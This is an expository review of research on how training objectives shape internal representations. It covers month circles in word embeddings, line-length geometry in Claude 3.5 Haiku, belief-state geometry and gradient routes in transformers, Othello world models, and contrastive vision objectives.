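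A plot of the two strongest components would therefore show twelve points around a circle. On the third axis, the points would rise and fall twice around the circle, by about half its radius, bending it into a saddle. Plotting two components from different pairs against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the figure that two sine waves of different frequencies trace, such as an arch or a figure of eight. For σ = 1, the flat circle accounts for only about 60% of the variance among the months, so the usual two-dimensional plot omits about 40%.

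Unlike months, years don't wrap around, so the ends of the range change the waves. With σ = 1, the first three components complete about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles between the first year and the last. The first rises over most of the range and the second makes a single hump, so they trace a horseshoe when plotted against each other. Later components add ripples to this curve. The slow waves come first, so a linear probe can recover a date or a latitude from a few components.

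However, the derivation needs more than the loss. The original word2vec keeps separate vectors for words and contexts, so an invertible linear map could stretch the circle into an ellipse without changing the loss. A language model's final vectors have the same freedom. The 2025 analysis rules this out by using one vector per word for both roles. In the 2026 paper, the two sets of vectors start as rotated copies of each other, and gradient descent keeps them matched.

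### How well the prediction fits

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on embeddings from the English Wikipedia of November 2023, about 2.7 billion words after cleaning. They estimated σ from the word counts, not the embeddings, so they did not adjust the predicted shape to fit the observed one. Months and years had the predicted waves with about the right relative amplitudes, but the predicted overall size was usually wrong. The formula assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the real matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

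Earlier researchers had found circles of months in language models, but the Lissajous curves were a new prediction. When the team treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates traced the predicted curves. The prediction would have failed if month counts had depended on the particular months as well as the interval between them, since that would have given a different shape.

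The theory also predicts the geometry in a language model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, fairly well. The team gave it prompts of the form "The month of the year is" followed by a month, and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The months again formed a circle and the years a rippled curve. The proofs cover only word embeddings, but the team suggests that the match occurs because language models learn the statistics of word pairs early and build on them. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) partly connects the two settings by extending the matrix-factorisation view to next-token training and treating concepts as principal components of the training data's statistics. However, it draws on exact solutions for the course of training that require a squared-error loss, which language models don't use.

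Gemma also differs from the theory in ways that whole-word counts do not explain. It processes numbers digit by digit, and its vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar because those years end in the same digits.

The evidence is weaker for the 48 contiguous US states. The states are not evenly spaced, so the researchers had to compute the eigenvectors numerically from a matrix whose entries decrease with the distance between states. They chose its two parameters by eye, though they report that the result hardly depends on them. The leading components varied slowly across the map in the theory's predictions, in word embeddings, in a text-embedding model and in Gemma. They left out Gemma's strongest component, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest.

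### Deleting the months' shared counts

The abstract of the 2026 paper describes a further test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together. In the actual experiment, the team left the text unchanged and set the matrix entry for every pair of months to zero, the value for words that occur together exactly as often as expected by chance. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products between their vectors closely resembled the deleted entries. Removing whole sentences would have been a somewhat harsher test, because it would also have removed the information in those sentences about months and other words.

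The circle survives because many other words carry the season. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" and "hurricane" do the reverse. Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each seasonal word i a centre t_i in the year. At time t the word has probability P(i)[1 + g(t − t_i)], where g is highest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If two words are independent of each other once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

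P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(t_i − t_j)],

where K measures how much the two words' seasons overlap. The symmetry that the first derivation assumed for months now follows for every seasonal word. With N such words, the eigenvalues that belong to the season grow in proportion to N, while the deletion changes only 144 entries however large N is. For a large vocabulary, the leading eigenvectors therefore hardly move.

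The circle depends on the limited number of dimensions. In the simplest version of the theory, vectors with as many dimensions as there are words would reproduce the edited matrix exactly, including its zeros, and the circle would disappear. Vectors with 1,000 dimensions can reproduce only the strongest patterns in the whole vocabulary. One of these is the seasonal pattern, which puts the months back in order.

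Smaller experiments support this explanation. The team computed embeddings for only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with the month–month entries at zero, and recovered the circle. When they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead, the months came out in no clear order. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of seasonal words. Words drawn at random from the vocabulary also reduced the error, though more slowly. This is stronger evidence than the success of the seasonal words, which the team had selected for their strong relation to the months' own embeddings.

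### A curve that a model computes with

Word embeddings that only fit Wikipedia word counts arrange the months in a circle. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains a similar curve inside a language model by how the model uses it. The paper studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. The model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. It receives only tokens, which aren't labelled with their length.

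Researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and the model usually placed the line breaks correctly by the third line. Ten features responded to ranges of the character count, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, with wider ranges at higher counts. The researchers then averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. These averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe could still predict the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), so a successful linear probe reveals little about the shape of a representation.

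Interventions showed that the model uses this six-dimensional subspace. Removing it from an early layer greatly increased the loss only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose next word was "aluminum", replacing the count's encoding with the average encoding for other counts changed whether the model predicted a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between keeping counts distinct and using few dimensions. Giving each of 150 counts its own direction would take up too many dimensions. A straight line would take up only one, but either the vectors for high counts would have to be very long or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart. A curve in a few dimensions keeps the vectors similar in length and the neighbours distinct.

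Using several dimensions also lets the model compare the count with the line width. In one dimension, it could only multiply the two, and the product has no natural threshold. The extra dimensions let an attention head rotate the curve of counts relative to the curve of widths. The directions for counts and widths have cosines of at most about 0.25 before the rotation, but afterwards a count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width, so the head responds when the line is nearly full. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

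To explain the ripples, the team imagined 150 points around a circle, each similar to its neighbours and unrelated to the rest, and kept only the top five eigenvectors of the table of similarities. Similarity in that table depends only on distance, so the eigenvectors are sines and cosines, and the mathematics is the same as for the months. The table for months comes from counts of words in the text. No token means "42 characters into the line", so a count of which words occur together can't supply the table for line positions. That table comes from the need to tell the positions apart. This need also comes from the training objective, because a model that loses track of its position in the line has a higher next-token loss at the breaks.

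The two accounts therefore explain different curves and compete only where both could apply. A language model's circle of months might exist because it helps the model answer questions such as which month comes five months after November. The Wikipedia embeddings are evidence against this explanation of the circle's origin, since they also have the circle but don't answer such questions. A model may still use the circle once it has one, but *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues as evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without computing with it.

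Even for line breaks, shape and use are only loosely linked. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fine-tuned copies of a model in several ways and measured how many characters off their line breaks were. Training on the task itself brought the error to 4.6 characters. Training the model's activity towards an ideal helix gave 7.3, and training it towards an evenly spaced line gave 8.4, so the curved target helped more than the straight one. But task training made the model much better at line-breaking while barely changing its fit to the helix over counts from 20 to 300, with an R² of 0.19 against 0.18 for the original model.

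### What the season adds

The deletion test rules out the most minimal reading of the month circle, that it only records which months people mention together. The months keep their places because of their relations to skiing, beaches, hurricanes and many other things that vary over the year. People write about these things alongside particular months because of real seasonal patterns. In that sense, the season explains both the word counts and the circle. This supports a concept-level reading more than a list of month pairs would.

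But the embedding still depends only on word counts, and the circle contains less information than the calendar. In the theory, the counts for two months depend only on how far apart they are, not on which comes first. A backwards calendar would therefore give the same counts and the same circle, so the circle doesn't encode whether February comes before or after January. It also doesn't encode when winter is. If every seasonal word moved by six months, as it might in text from the southern hemisphere, the circle would stay the same, and only the months' positions relative to "ski" and "beach" would change.

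The embeddings also follow the text in some places where the text departs from the calendar. "May" lies off the circle because it is also a verb, and the researchers had to leave it out when they computed the axes for the months. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. Such detailed oddities support deflation. Something similar happens to the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted the string "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to code, it drew attention from heads that normally attend to the last line break, and disrupted the model's prediction of a new line. Most other strings with a strong effect also came from code or served as separators.

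In Gemma, "May" stays out of place on the circle of months through all the layers when the prompt contains only the name of the month. When the prompt begins "The month of the year is", "May" moves towards its place through successive layers. Fixed word counts can't explain this, because they average the month and the verb together. Next-token training can, because different words follow the month and the verb, but that explanation assumes the model distinguishes the two, which brings the feature's meaning closer to its label.

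Gupta and colleagues tested whether the points between days of the week on the circle in Llama-3.1-8B represent times, such as the hours between Monday and Tuesday, and found little evidence that they do. Mentioning a time of day moved a day's vector around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Steering the model from one day towards the next had almost no effect on the hour it predicted for a train. In nearly 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text, the vectors fell into seven clusters with almost nothing between them. A theory based on word counts would predict this, because it assigns positions only to the seven words.

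## How next-token training produces features the next token does not need

Word counts give each word a single vector, but a language model computes a new one at every point in a text. Its loss at that point depends only on how well it predicts the next token. The simplest prediction is that these vectors contain exactly what helps predict the next token. The next-token optimum seems to support this, because a model at that optimum can drop from its final vector any difference that doesn't change the output.

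Transformers trained only to predict the next token also carry information that is irrelevant to that token. In Othello, for example, this can include which player owns a disc that doesn't affect which moves are legal next. The training loss can explain such features only through its terms for other positions in the sequence.

### Keeping track of a hidden source

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) start from what an ideal predictor would have to track. Their token sources are hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. One source emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and starts again. A predictor that joins partway through can't tell where the source is in this cycle, so the best it can do is keep a probability for each of the three hidden states. This list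 of probabilities is the belief state.

Let η be the belief state, written as a row. Let T^(x) be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits token x and moves to state j. After token x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state

η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

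Two contexts can lead to the same next-token prediction but different belief states. If the predictor has seen 0, 1, the source will emit its random digit next. If it has seen 1, 0, the source is equally likely to emit its fixed 0 or its fixed 1. Either way, the next token is 0 with probability one half. But the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first context and has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 in the second. A model that merged the two contexts would predict the next token just as well, but it could do worse on the one after it.

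Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, on two other sources. One of them, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points that can occur form a fractal. A linear regression from the final residual stream to the true belief states recovered this fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the original result wasn't just a matter of finding the expected shape in a large space. Mess3 is a poor test of the simple prediction, though, because its next-token probabilities are enough to work out the belief state.

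The other source, called RRXOR, is a better test. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), and matched the distances between next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). The full geometry appeared only when the activations of all the layers were joined together, not in the final layer or any other single layer. Joining the layers makes the test somewhat easier, because the regression has more numbers to work with. But a transformer can reach the optimum without the full geometry in its final layer, since that layer only has to produce the output.

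It is less clear why a transformer should track belief states. A recurrent network, which passes a single state from one token to the next, must keep in that state everything that could affect a later prediction. A transformer can use attention to go back to earlier tokens and work out what it needs later. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious". They also cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand. It solves RRXOR perfectly without a linear representation of the belief states. Gradient descent therefore tends to find this geometry even though reaching the lowest loss does not require it.

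### From toy sources to natural-looking text

These sources have three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for the same geometry in six open-weight language models. They gave the models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov sources, without further training. Once the predictions had settled, linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. The probes recovered more about the belief states than the next-token probabilities could explain, except for Mess3, where the theory predicts nothing more to recover.

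Balcells and colleagues also intervened on the directions the probes had identified. Setting the activity to the correct belief state left predictions about as good as before, while substituting an unrelated one made them much worse, which supports the view that the models use the belief state. But Qwen3.5-9B's outputs were typically only as accurate as those of a predictor that looks back three to five tokens, so its residual stream held more information than its outputs reflected. The experiment also can't show what the models learned from their training text, because most of the 40 sources were new to them and had to be worked out from the prompt.

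In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tested training itself by hiding a known variable in a training set. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it, at each token, along one of eight unrelated feature directions. The active direction followed a random walk around a ring, staying the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moving to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a transformer from scratch on the documents alone.

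A probe on the new model recovered the ideal observer's belief state with an R² of 0.49 and picked the active direction 57.7% of the time. The ideal observer, which had access to the steered model's probabilities and the rules of the walk, picked it 76.2% of the time. Much of the probe's success didn't depend on the ring, because each token carries some evidence about the current direction. A probe on a control model trained on text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents.

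The arrangement of the eight states is more informative. Jerpelea averaged the model's activity for each state, using only text from before the first switch so that traces of a neighbouring state could not create a ring. The true ring order fitted these averages better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders and accounted for 38% of their variance. In the control model, which was trained on the same eight directions without the ring, the true order fitted no better than most. The model's geometry thus reflected how the hidden variable changed over time, much as the circle of months reflected the seasons in the word counts.

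Researchers have not yet confirmed that models represent beliefs about the variables that shape ordinary text, such as topic or syntax, in this way. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained model for simplexes (triangles and their higher-dimensional analogues), the shapes that belief states occupy. It reports some candidates but calls them preliminary.

### Three routes for the gradient

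The theory of optimal prediction describes which features a perfect predictor could use, but not how training would produce them. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) study which parts of the gradient produce features that are useless for predicting the next token. They call a feature useless if some optimal predictor of that token doesn't compute it.

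Take the residual stream at position i after layer k, and call it r. Let L_j be the loss on the prediction made at position j. Let L_j* be the same loss with the gradient blocked at r, so that the value is unchanged but no training signal passes back through r. The gradient then splits into three parts:

- **Direct learning:** ∇L_i − ∇L_i*. This is the signal from the next-token prediction at position i that passes through r.
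- **Pre-caching:** the sum over later positions j of ∇L_j − ∇L_j*. Later positions can read r through attention, so their losses also send a signal back through it.
- **Circuit sharing:** the sum over all positions of ∇L_j*. This signal doesn't pass through r, but it changes weights that the transformer uses at every position, including the weights that compute r.

The three parts add up exactly to the gradient of the total loss. A feature that does not help predict the next token at position i can therefore develop there because a later position uses it, or because the same weights compute it elsewhere in the text, where it is useful.

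Rofin and colleagues block the last two routes separately. To block pre-caching, they use myopic training, which Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine introduced in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024). Later positions still read from earlier ones, but no gradient flows back along that path, so training does not push earlier positions to prepare information for later ones. To block circuit sharing, they use one set of weights before a chosen position and another set from there on. With both restrictions, only the next-token losses in the first part of the text train the weights used there, which is close to what the simple prediction assumes.

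They tried these restrictions on two small tasks, each with ten random tokens followed by ten output tokens. In Majority, the output tokens come from the most frequent tokens in the random part. In Conditioned Majority, they come from the tokens that most often followed "A". The useful features are "the most frequent token so far" and "the preceding token is A". Neither helps predict the next token until the output starts, because the earlier tokens are random.

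With both routes blocked, probes recovered these features least reliably from the random part, and opening either route improved recovery. The effect on task accuracy depended on how many steps the solution takes. All versions of the model reached at least 96% accuracy on the first output token of Majority. On Conditioned Majority, models without pre-caching reached only 76%, compared with 99% or 100% for the others. That task needs one attention layer to mark the tokens that follow an "A" and another to gather the marked tokens. The marks don't help predict the next token at any position, so without pre-caching, training gives the model no signal to make them.

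### Othello, square by square

Othello provides a larger test. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs. Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves, represents the board. Shai and colleagues suggest it does so because Othello has no hidden information, so the board determines what can happen later and serves as the belief state. They add that a belief state over all possible boards would need far more dimensions than the residual stream has, so the model would have to compress it.

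The gradient routes suggest what gets lost in compression. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on about five million random legal games. They counted an occupied square as useful if changing the owner of its disc would change the set of legal next moves, and as useless otherwise. Probes recovered the useful squares better than the useless ones in every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

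To find out where this gap came from, the team trained the model twice with the same starting weights and the same order of data. The first run supplied the final model and a probe direction **w** for each square. During the second run, they measured the mismatch

R = ½ (**w**·r − **w**·r_final)²,

where r is the residual stream at that stage of training and r_final is the residual stream of the finished model on the same game. The influence of a route is the rate at which its share of each weight update reduces R, added up over the whole of training. These are the 95% confidence intervals, in arbitrary units:

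| Route | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

As the simple prediction implies, direct learning has a positive influence on the useful squares and an influence indistinguishable from zero on the useless ones. But the useless squares still get a positive influence from the other two routes, mostly, it seems, from circuit sharing. This suggests that the model represents these squares mainly because it uses the same weights to compute them at moments when they matter, and to a lesser extent because later moves will need the information.

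The figures come from a single training run, 16 central squares and every fourth move, and Rofin and colleagues describe the results for individual positions as noisy. A route with a small influence may still be necessary. When they blocked pre-caching altogether, the model represented the board much less well and never reached the normal model's accuracy. This myopic training was also less stable, which could explain part of the difference. Pre-caching may also make certain circuits possible, as in Conditioned Majority, with other routes then providing most of the strengthening.

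### Why such world models are fragile

A model of the board in which some squares get a weaker signal than others might fail in particular ways. Researchers disagree about how good these board models are. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board, with accuracies of up to 99%. Keyon Vafa and coauthors reach more pessimistic conclusions in two papers.

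In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider domains with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They prove that a model recovers the rules completely if it allows exactly the right next tokens after every legal sequence. But a model that almost always picks a legal next token may have recovered none of the rules. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a model that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

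"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" tests longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model should allow the same continuations after both. A transformer trained on the shortest routes between points in Manhattan made legal turns nearly every time, and a probe could read the current intersection from the transformer's activations 91% of the time. But the model treated two routes to the same state alike in only 10% of cases. When 1% of its turns were replaced with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%.

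Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested which boards Othello models confuse. They fine-tuned each model on 100 small datasets that gave random labels to boards, then checked whether its predictions distinguished boards it had not seen labels for. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer scored 0.625 for pairs of boards with different legal moves, but 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves. Four other architectures showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned models to output the whole board, the predicted boards often contained errors but had the correct set of legal moves.

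The gradient routes explain this pattern well. Boards with the same legal moves differ only in ways that have no direct influence on learning, so the model represents the differences less strongly, though it doesn't lose them altogether. In the same study, the transformer identified the player with more discs with 95.6% accuracy after next-token training, compared with 75.4% for a model that started from random weights. That task depends on every disc on the board, including those that don't affect the next move. Yuan and Søgaard's high accuracies are also compatible with this explanation, because the remaining errors may be concentrated on squares that matter less.

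The three gradient routes don't explain all of the fragility. In the 2024 tests, an Othello model trained on real championship games treated two move sequences leading to the same board alike in 0% of cases, while one trained on synthetic games did so in 98%. When random legal moves were substituted 10% of the time, the championship model produced valid games 5% of the time and the synthetic model 97%. Both models had the same three routes, so the difference must come from the data. Yet expert players choose moves for strategic reasons, which should make more of the board useful for predicting the next move.

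A likely explanation is the range of continuations in the training set, since the loss on a later token can shape earlier features only if that token occurs in the training data. In random play, many different moves follow a given board, so almost every disc eventually matters in some game. Expert play has fewer continuations. The Manhattan results fit this explanation. A transformer trained on random walks did much better than one trained on shortest routes, and it still produced valid routes when 10% of its turns were random.

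### Stories and a larger language model

In natural language, unlike in Othello, researchers can't list which features are useless for the next token. Rofin and colleagues instead trained small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, both normally and with pre-caching blocked. The loss was 2.53 for the normal models and 3.29 for those with pre-caching blocked. The difference of 0.76 means the normal models gave the actual next token about twice the probability, on a geometric average.

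Pre-caching made little difference to syntax, however. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well in both kinds of model, and direct learning influenced these features more than pre-caching did in every layer. This is not surprising, because a word's part of speech helps a lot in predicting the next word. Among the features tested, only a token's position in the original story was influenced more by pre-caching than by direct learning, and this was in the middle layers. The models received only 64-token fragments, so they had to infer this position from the content.

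The large gap in loss is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Wu, Morris and Levine, who found that pre-caching mattered less in natural language but became more important with scale. They favour the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis that features that help with the next token also happen to help with later ones. Rofin and colleagues' models had only four layers and trained for 1,000 steps, so some of their gap may reflect how quickly myopic models learn rather than what they can eventually represent.

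Retraining a large model to measure influence would be too expensive. For Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues therefore used an approximation that needs only the finished model. They removed one sparse-autoencoder feature at a time at the token where it was most active, and measured how much the model's predictions changed at that position and over the tokens that followed. Their score is the ratio

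Q = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the next-token prediction),

with each change measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. A high Q suggests pre-caching, and a low Q suggests direct learning.

Among 14,565 features, Q ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. Features related to code, mathematics or the structure of text were more common at both extremes. The feature with the highest Q was for class and method definitions in programs, which can constrain code many lines later. Steering with high-Q features made the model produce more code and punctuation than average.

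These estimates have several limits. Q describes the neighbourhood of the finished model, not the path training took, and its derivation assumes the model fits the data perfectly. Q also leaves out circuit sharing, which seemed to be the main source of the useless features in Othello. Because Q is a ratio, it can be very large when a feature barely affects the next token, even if the later effect is modest. Language models also wrote the features' descriptions and decided which features concerned code or structure.

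Pre-caching is also different from planning. Rofin and colleagues trained a linear map to predict tokens further ahead from Gemma's current activity, and the map relied more on features with a low Q than on those with a high Q. So the features that best predict those tokens are mostly ones the model uses for the next token anyway, which supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

### When the loss becomes sensitive to a concept

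If the loss produces a feature, the loss gradient should be concentrated on that feature's directions at some point in training, probably before the feature is easy to read. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 19 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 410 million and one billion parameters. It covers 12 properties, including a word's frequency, its part of speech and whether a name refers to a person or a place.

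For each property, layer and checkpoint, they trained a linear probe and took the k directions that it used. They also computed **g**, the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the model's activity at the same position. If **U** is a matrix whose columns are the probe's directions, at right angles and of length one, the share of the gradient that falls on them is

π = Σ‖**U**ᵀ**g**‖² / Σ‖**g**‖².

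In a space of d dimensions, k random directions would capture a share of k/d on average. For part of speech in the smaller model, this is 15/1,024, or about 1.5%. Wang and colleagues define Concept Energy as log₂[π / (k/d)] minus the same quantity for a control probe trained on random labels. A value of 1 means that the gradient is twice as concentrated on the concept's directions as on the control's, relative to chance.

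Concept Energy was positive in about 90% of measurements from step 64 onwards. Its first clear peak came before the steepest rise in the probe's performance for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 of the 12 in the larger one. In most of the other cases, the two coincided. We would expect this order if the loss first becomes sensitive to a set of directions and training then makes the concept easier to read from them.

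The result depends on how the timing of Concept Energy is measured. Using its highest peak instead of its first, Concept Energy led decodability for 8 of the 12 properties in one model and 7 in the other. Using the step at which half of its total had accumulated, it led for only 4 in each model. Nearly half of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, so the gradient signal for a concept often rose again after the probe's performance had levelled off. For subject-verb agreement, the first peak and the steepest rise in decodability both came at around step 300, while the model's accuracy on grammar questions rose fastest at around step 1,400. A gradient signal can therefore come well before a change in behaviour even when it doesn't precede decodability.

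Wang and colleagues caution that Concept Energy doesn't show that the model relies on a concept. It also measures only direct learning, missing pre-caching and circuit sharing, because each gradient in the formula comes from the loss at the same position as the activity. This omission may matter little for part of speech, which TinyStories models learn mostly through direct learning. But Concept Energy could stay low while a model learned to represent an Othello square that doesn't affect the next move.

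### Which loss makes the prediction

Training lowers the sum of the next-token losses at all positions, using the same weights at each one. A feature that helps at some positions can therefore appear at others where it doesn't help predict the next token. Attention also lets the loss at one position change what the model computes at earlier ones. The simple prediction misses these effects because it treats each loss as if it had its own model. These effects depend on how a transformer works, so the explanation has to include the architecture as well as the summed loss.

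On this reading, the objective permits far more features. A feature may develop if it helps predict the next token, a later token, or a token in some other text where the same weights compute it. Almost any property of natural-language text meets one of these conditions, so the explanation could fit whatever researchers find. It is more informative when it predicts a difference, for example that board squares that affect the next move will be easier to decode than squares that don't, or that a two-step circuit will fail to develop without pre-caching.

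This account also predicts that a model won't learn a property that never helps it predict any token. Consistent with this, Jerpelea's control model didn't arrange the eight states in a ring when the ring played no part in producing its text. The evidence from physics is mixed. Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits. It predicted the orbits almost perfectly but gave nonsensical laws of gravity when fine-tuned to predict forces. A planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so representing that mass would do little to reduce the summed loss. However, the results were nearly the same for pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses do affect the motion. A property can therefore help predict some tokens without the model learning it in a form it can apply to new tasks.

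The summed loss brings a deflationary account of Othello-GPT much closer to the label "board state". The derivation from that loss includes discs that affect no current legal move, and probes find those discs too. A deflationary account therefore has to include most of the board as part of what the objective requires. If the objective required only the next token, the account would be that the model encodes the legal moves and not the board.

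## Changing the objective while keeping the data

If a loss explains a feature, training on a different loss should sometimes produce a different feature. Published models are a poor test of this because they also differ in their data. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that CLIP trained 32 times on 400 million captioned images, while DINO, which learns from images alone, had only 1.28 million images. If CLIP has a Spider-Man unit and DINO lacks one, the captions could be the reason, but DINO's training data may also have included hardly any pictures of Spider-Man.

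Comparisons across many models can still confound the objective with the training data. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) measured how similar 64 vision models were to one another on 23 sets of images. The training objective affected how well these similarities carried over from one set to another, while architecture and size mattered less. But only models trained on image–text pairs had used the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled collection, had learned from labels. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may confound their analysis.

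Several groups have therefore trained their own models on the same images with different losses. If one of the losses needs captions, the captions are extra data, so the experiment changes the data as well as the loss.

### Captions or distorted copies

SimCLR, an image-only method, makes two randomly distorted copies of each image by cropping, mirroring, blurring and recolouring it. Its loss has nearly the same form as CLIP's, but the model matches each copy with the other copy instead of with a caption. The scores that minimise the loss again follow PMI, now between distorted copies. SimCLR should therefore discard what the distortions change, such as exact colour, while CLIP should keep what people tend to mention in captions.

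In 2022, Santurkar and colleagues gave both methods the same images, the same distortions and the same type of image encoder. Some differences were unavoidable, since CLIP needs a separate text encoder and compares each item with half as many wrong answers. They then froze each network and trained linear probes for 12 other image-classification tasks.

On about 120,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset with five careful captions per image, the average accuracy was 56.0% for SimCLR and 57.5% for CLIP. CLIP's average rose to 61.3% when it was given one of the five captions at random each time. The comparison depended on the controls, because with only the cropping that CLIP normally uses, CLIP's average fell by 10% and SimCLR's by 50%.

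Captions from the web gave very different results. On 100,000 Flickr photographs with their original titles, SimCLR reached 55.5% and CLIP only 34.7%. People seldom use a title to describe what a photograph shows. Replacing the titles with captions from BLIP, a captioning model, raised CLIP's accuracy to 54.8%, and using five such captions per image raised it to 58.8%. The images and the loss stayed the same, so better captions raised accuracy by at least 20 points, though some of the gain presumably came from what BLIP learned from its own training data.

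More data also helped. With 500,000 Flickr photographs and their original titles, CLIP reached 58.8% and SimCLR 55.4%, and giving SimCLR still more images did not close the gap. Another test used artificial captions for COCO, written from lists of the objects in each picture. CLIP reached 59.2% when the captions named every object and always used the same word for it, and 56.6% when they used random synonyms and left out some objects. Variation in wording that has nothing to do with the picture probably acts as noise, which a small dataset can't average out.

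The model that scored 34.7% and the one that scored 58.8% were both trained by contrastive matching of images and captions, which limits what anyone could predict from the loss alone. However, these accuracies don't show which features the networks learned.

### Where the representations diverge

Two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways. To compare their internal activity, researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA). They run the same inputs through both networks and, for each network, make a table of the inner products between its vectors for every pair of inputs. After centring the two tables, which gives K and L, they compute

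CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √( Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij² ).

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the tables. It is 1 if the tables are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Rotating a network's activity leaves its table unchanged, so CKA can't detect whether a feature lies on a single unit.

Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, trained networks of one design on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, some with the class labels and others with SimCLR. The two kinds of network had similar representations through most of their depth, then diverged rapidly in the last few layers. There, the SimCLR networks became less sensitive to the image distortions used in their training, and the supervised networks arranged images more strictly by class. One would expect both changes from the networks' losses.

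As the SimCLR networks learned to ignore distortions, they also came to separate the classes without labels, but the supervised networks did not learn to ignore distortions. The SimCLR networks trained for 1,300 passes over the data with strong distortions, while the supervised networks trained for 300 passes with milder ones. Some of the late divergence may come from these differences in training.

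*Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) found a split at much earlier layers among three image-only methods, all using the same transformer and the same ImageNet photographs. DINO and MoCo-V3 train a network to give similar vectors to different views of one image. MAE hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. DINO and MoCo-V3 were similar except in their last three blocks, but MAE differed from both from early in the network, mainly in its attention and normalisation layers. Changing the objective also made more difference than replacing the transformer with a convolutional network, an older design for images.

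The two studies probably find the split at different depths because they compare different pairs of losses. Label prediction and SimCLR both reward a network for discarding detail, while filling in missing pixels rewards it for keeping detail.

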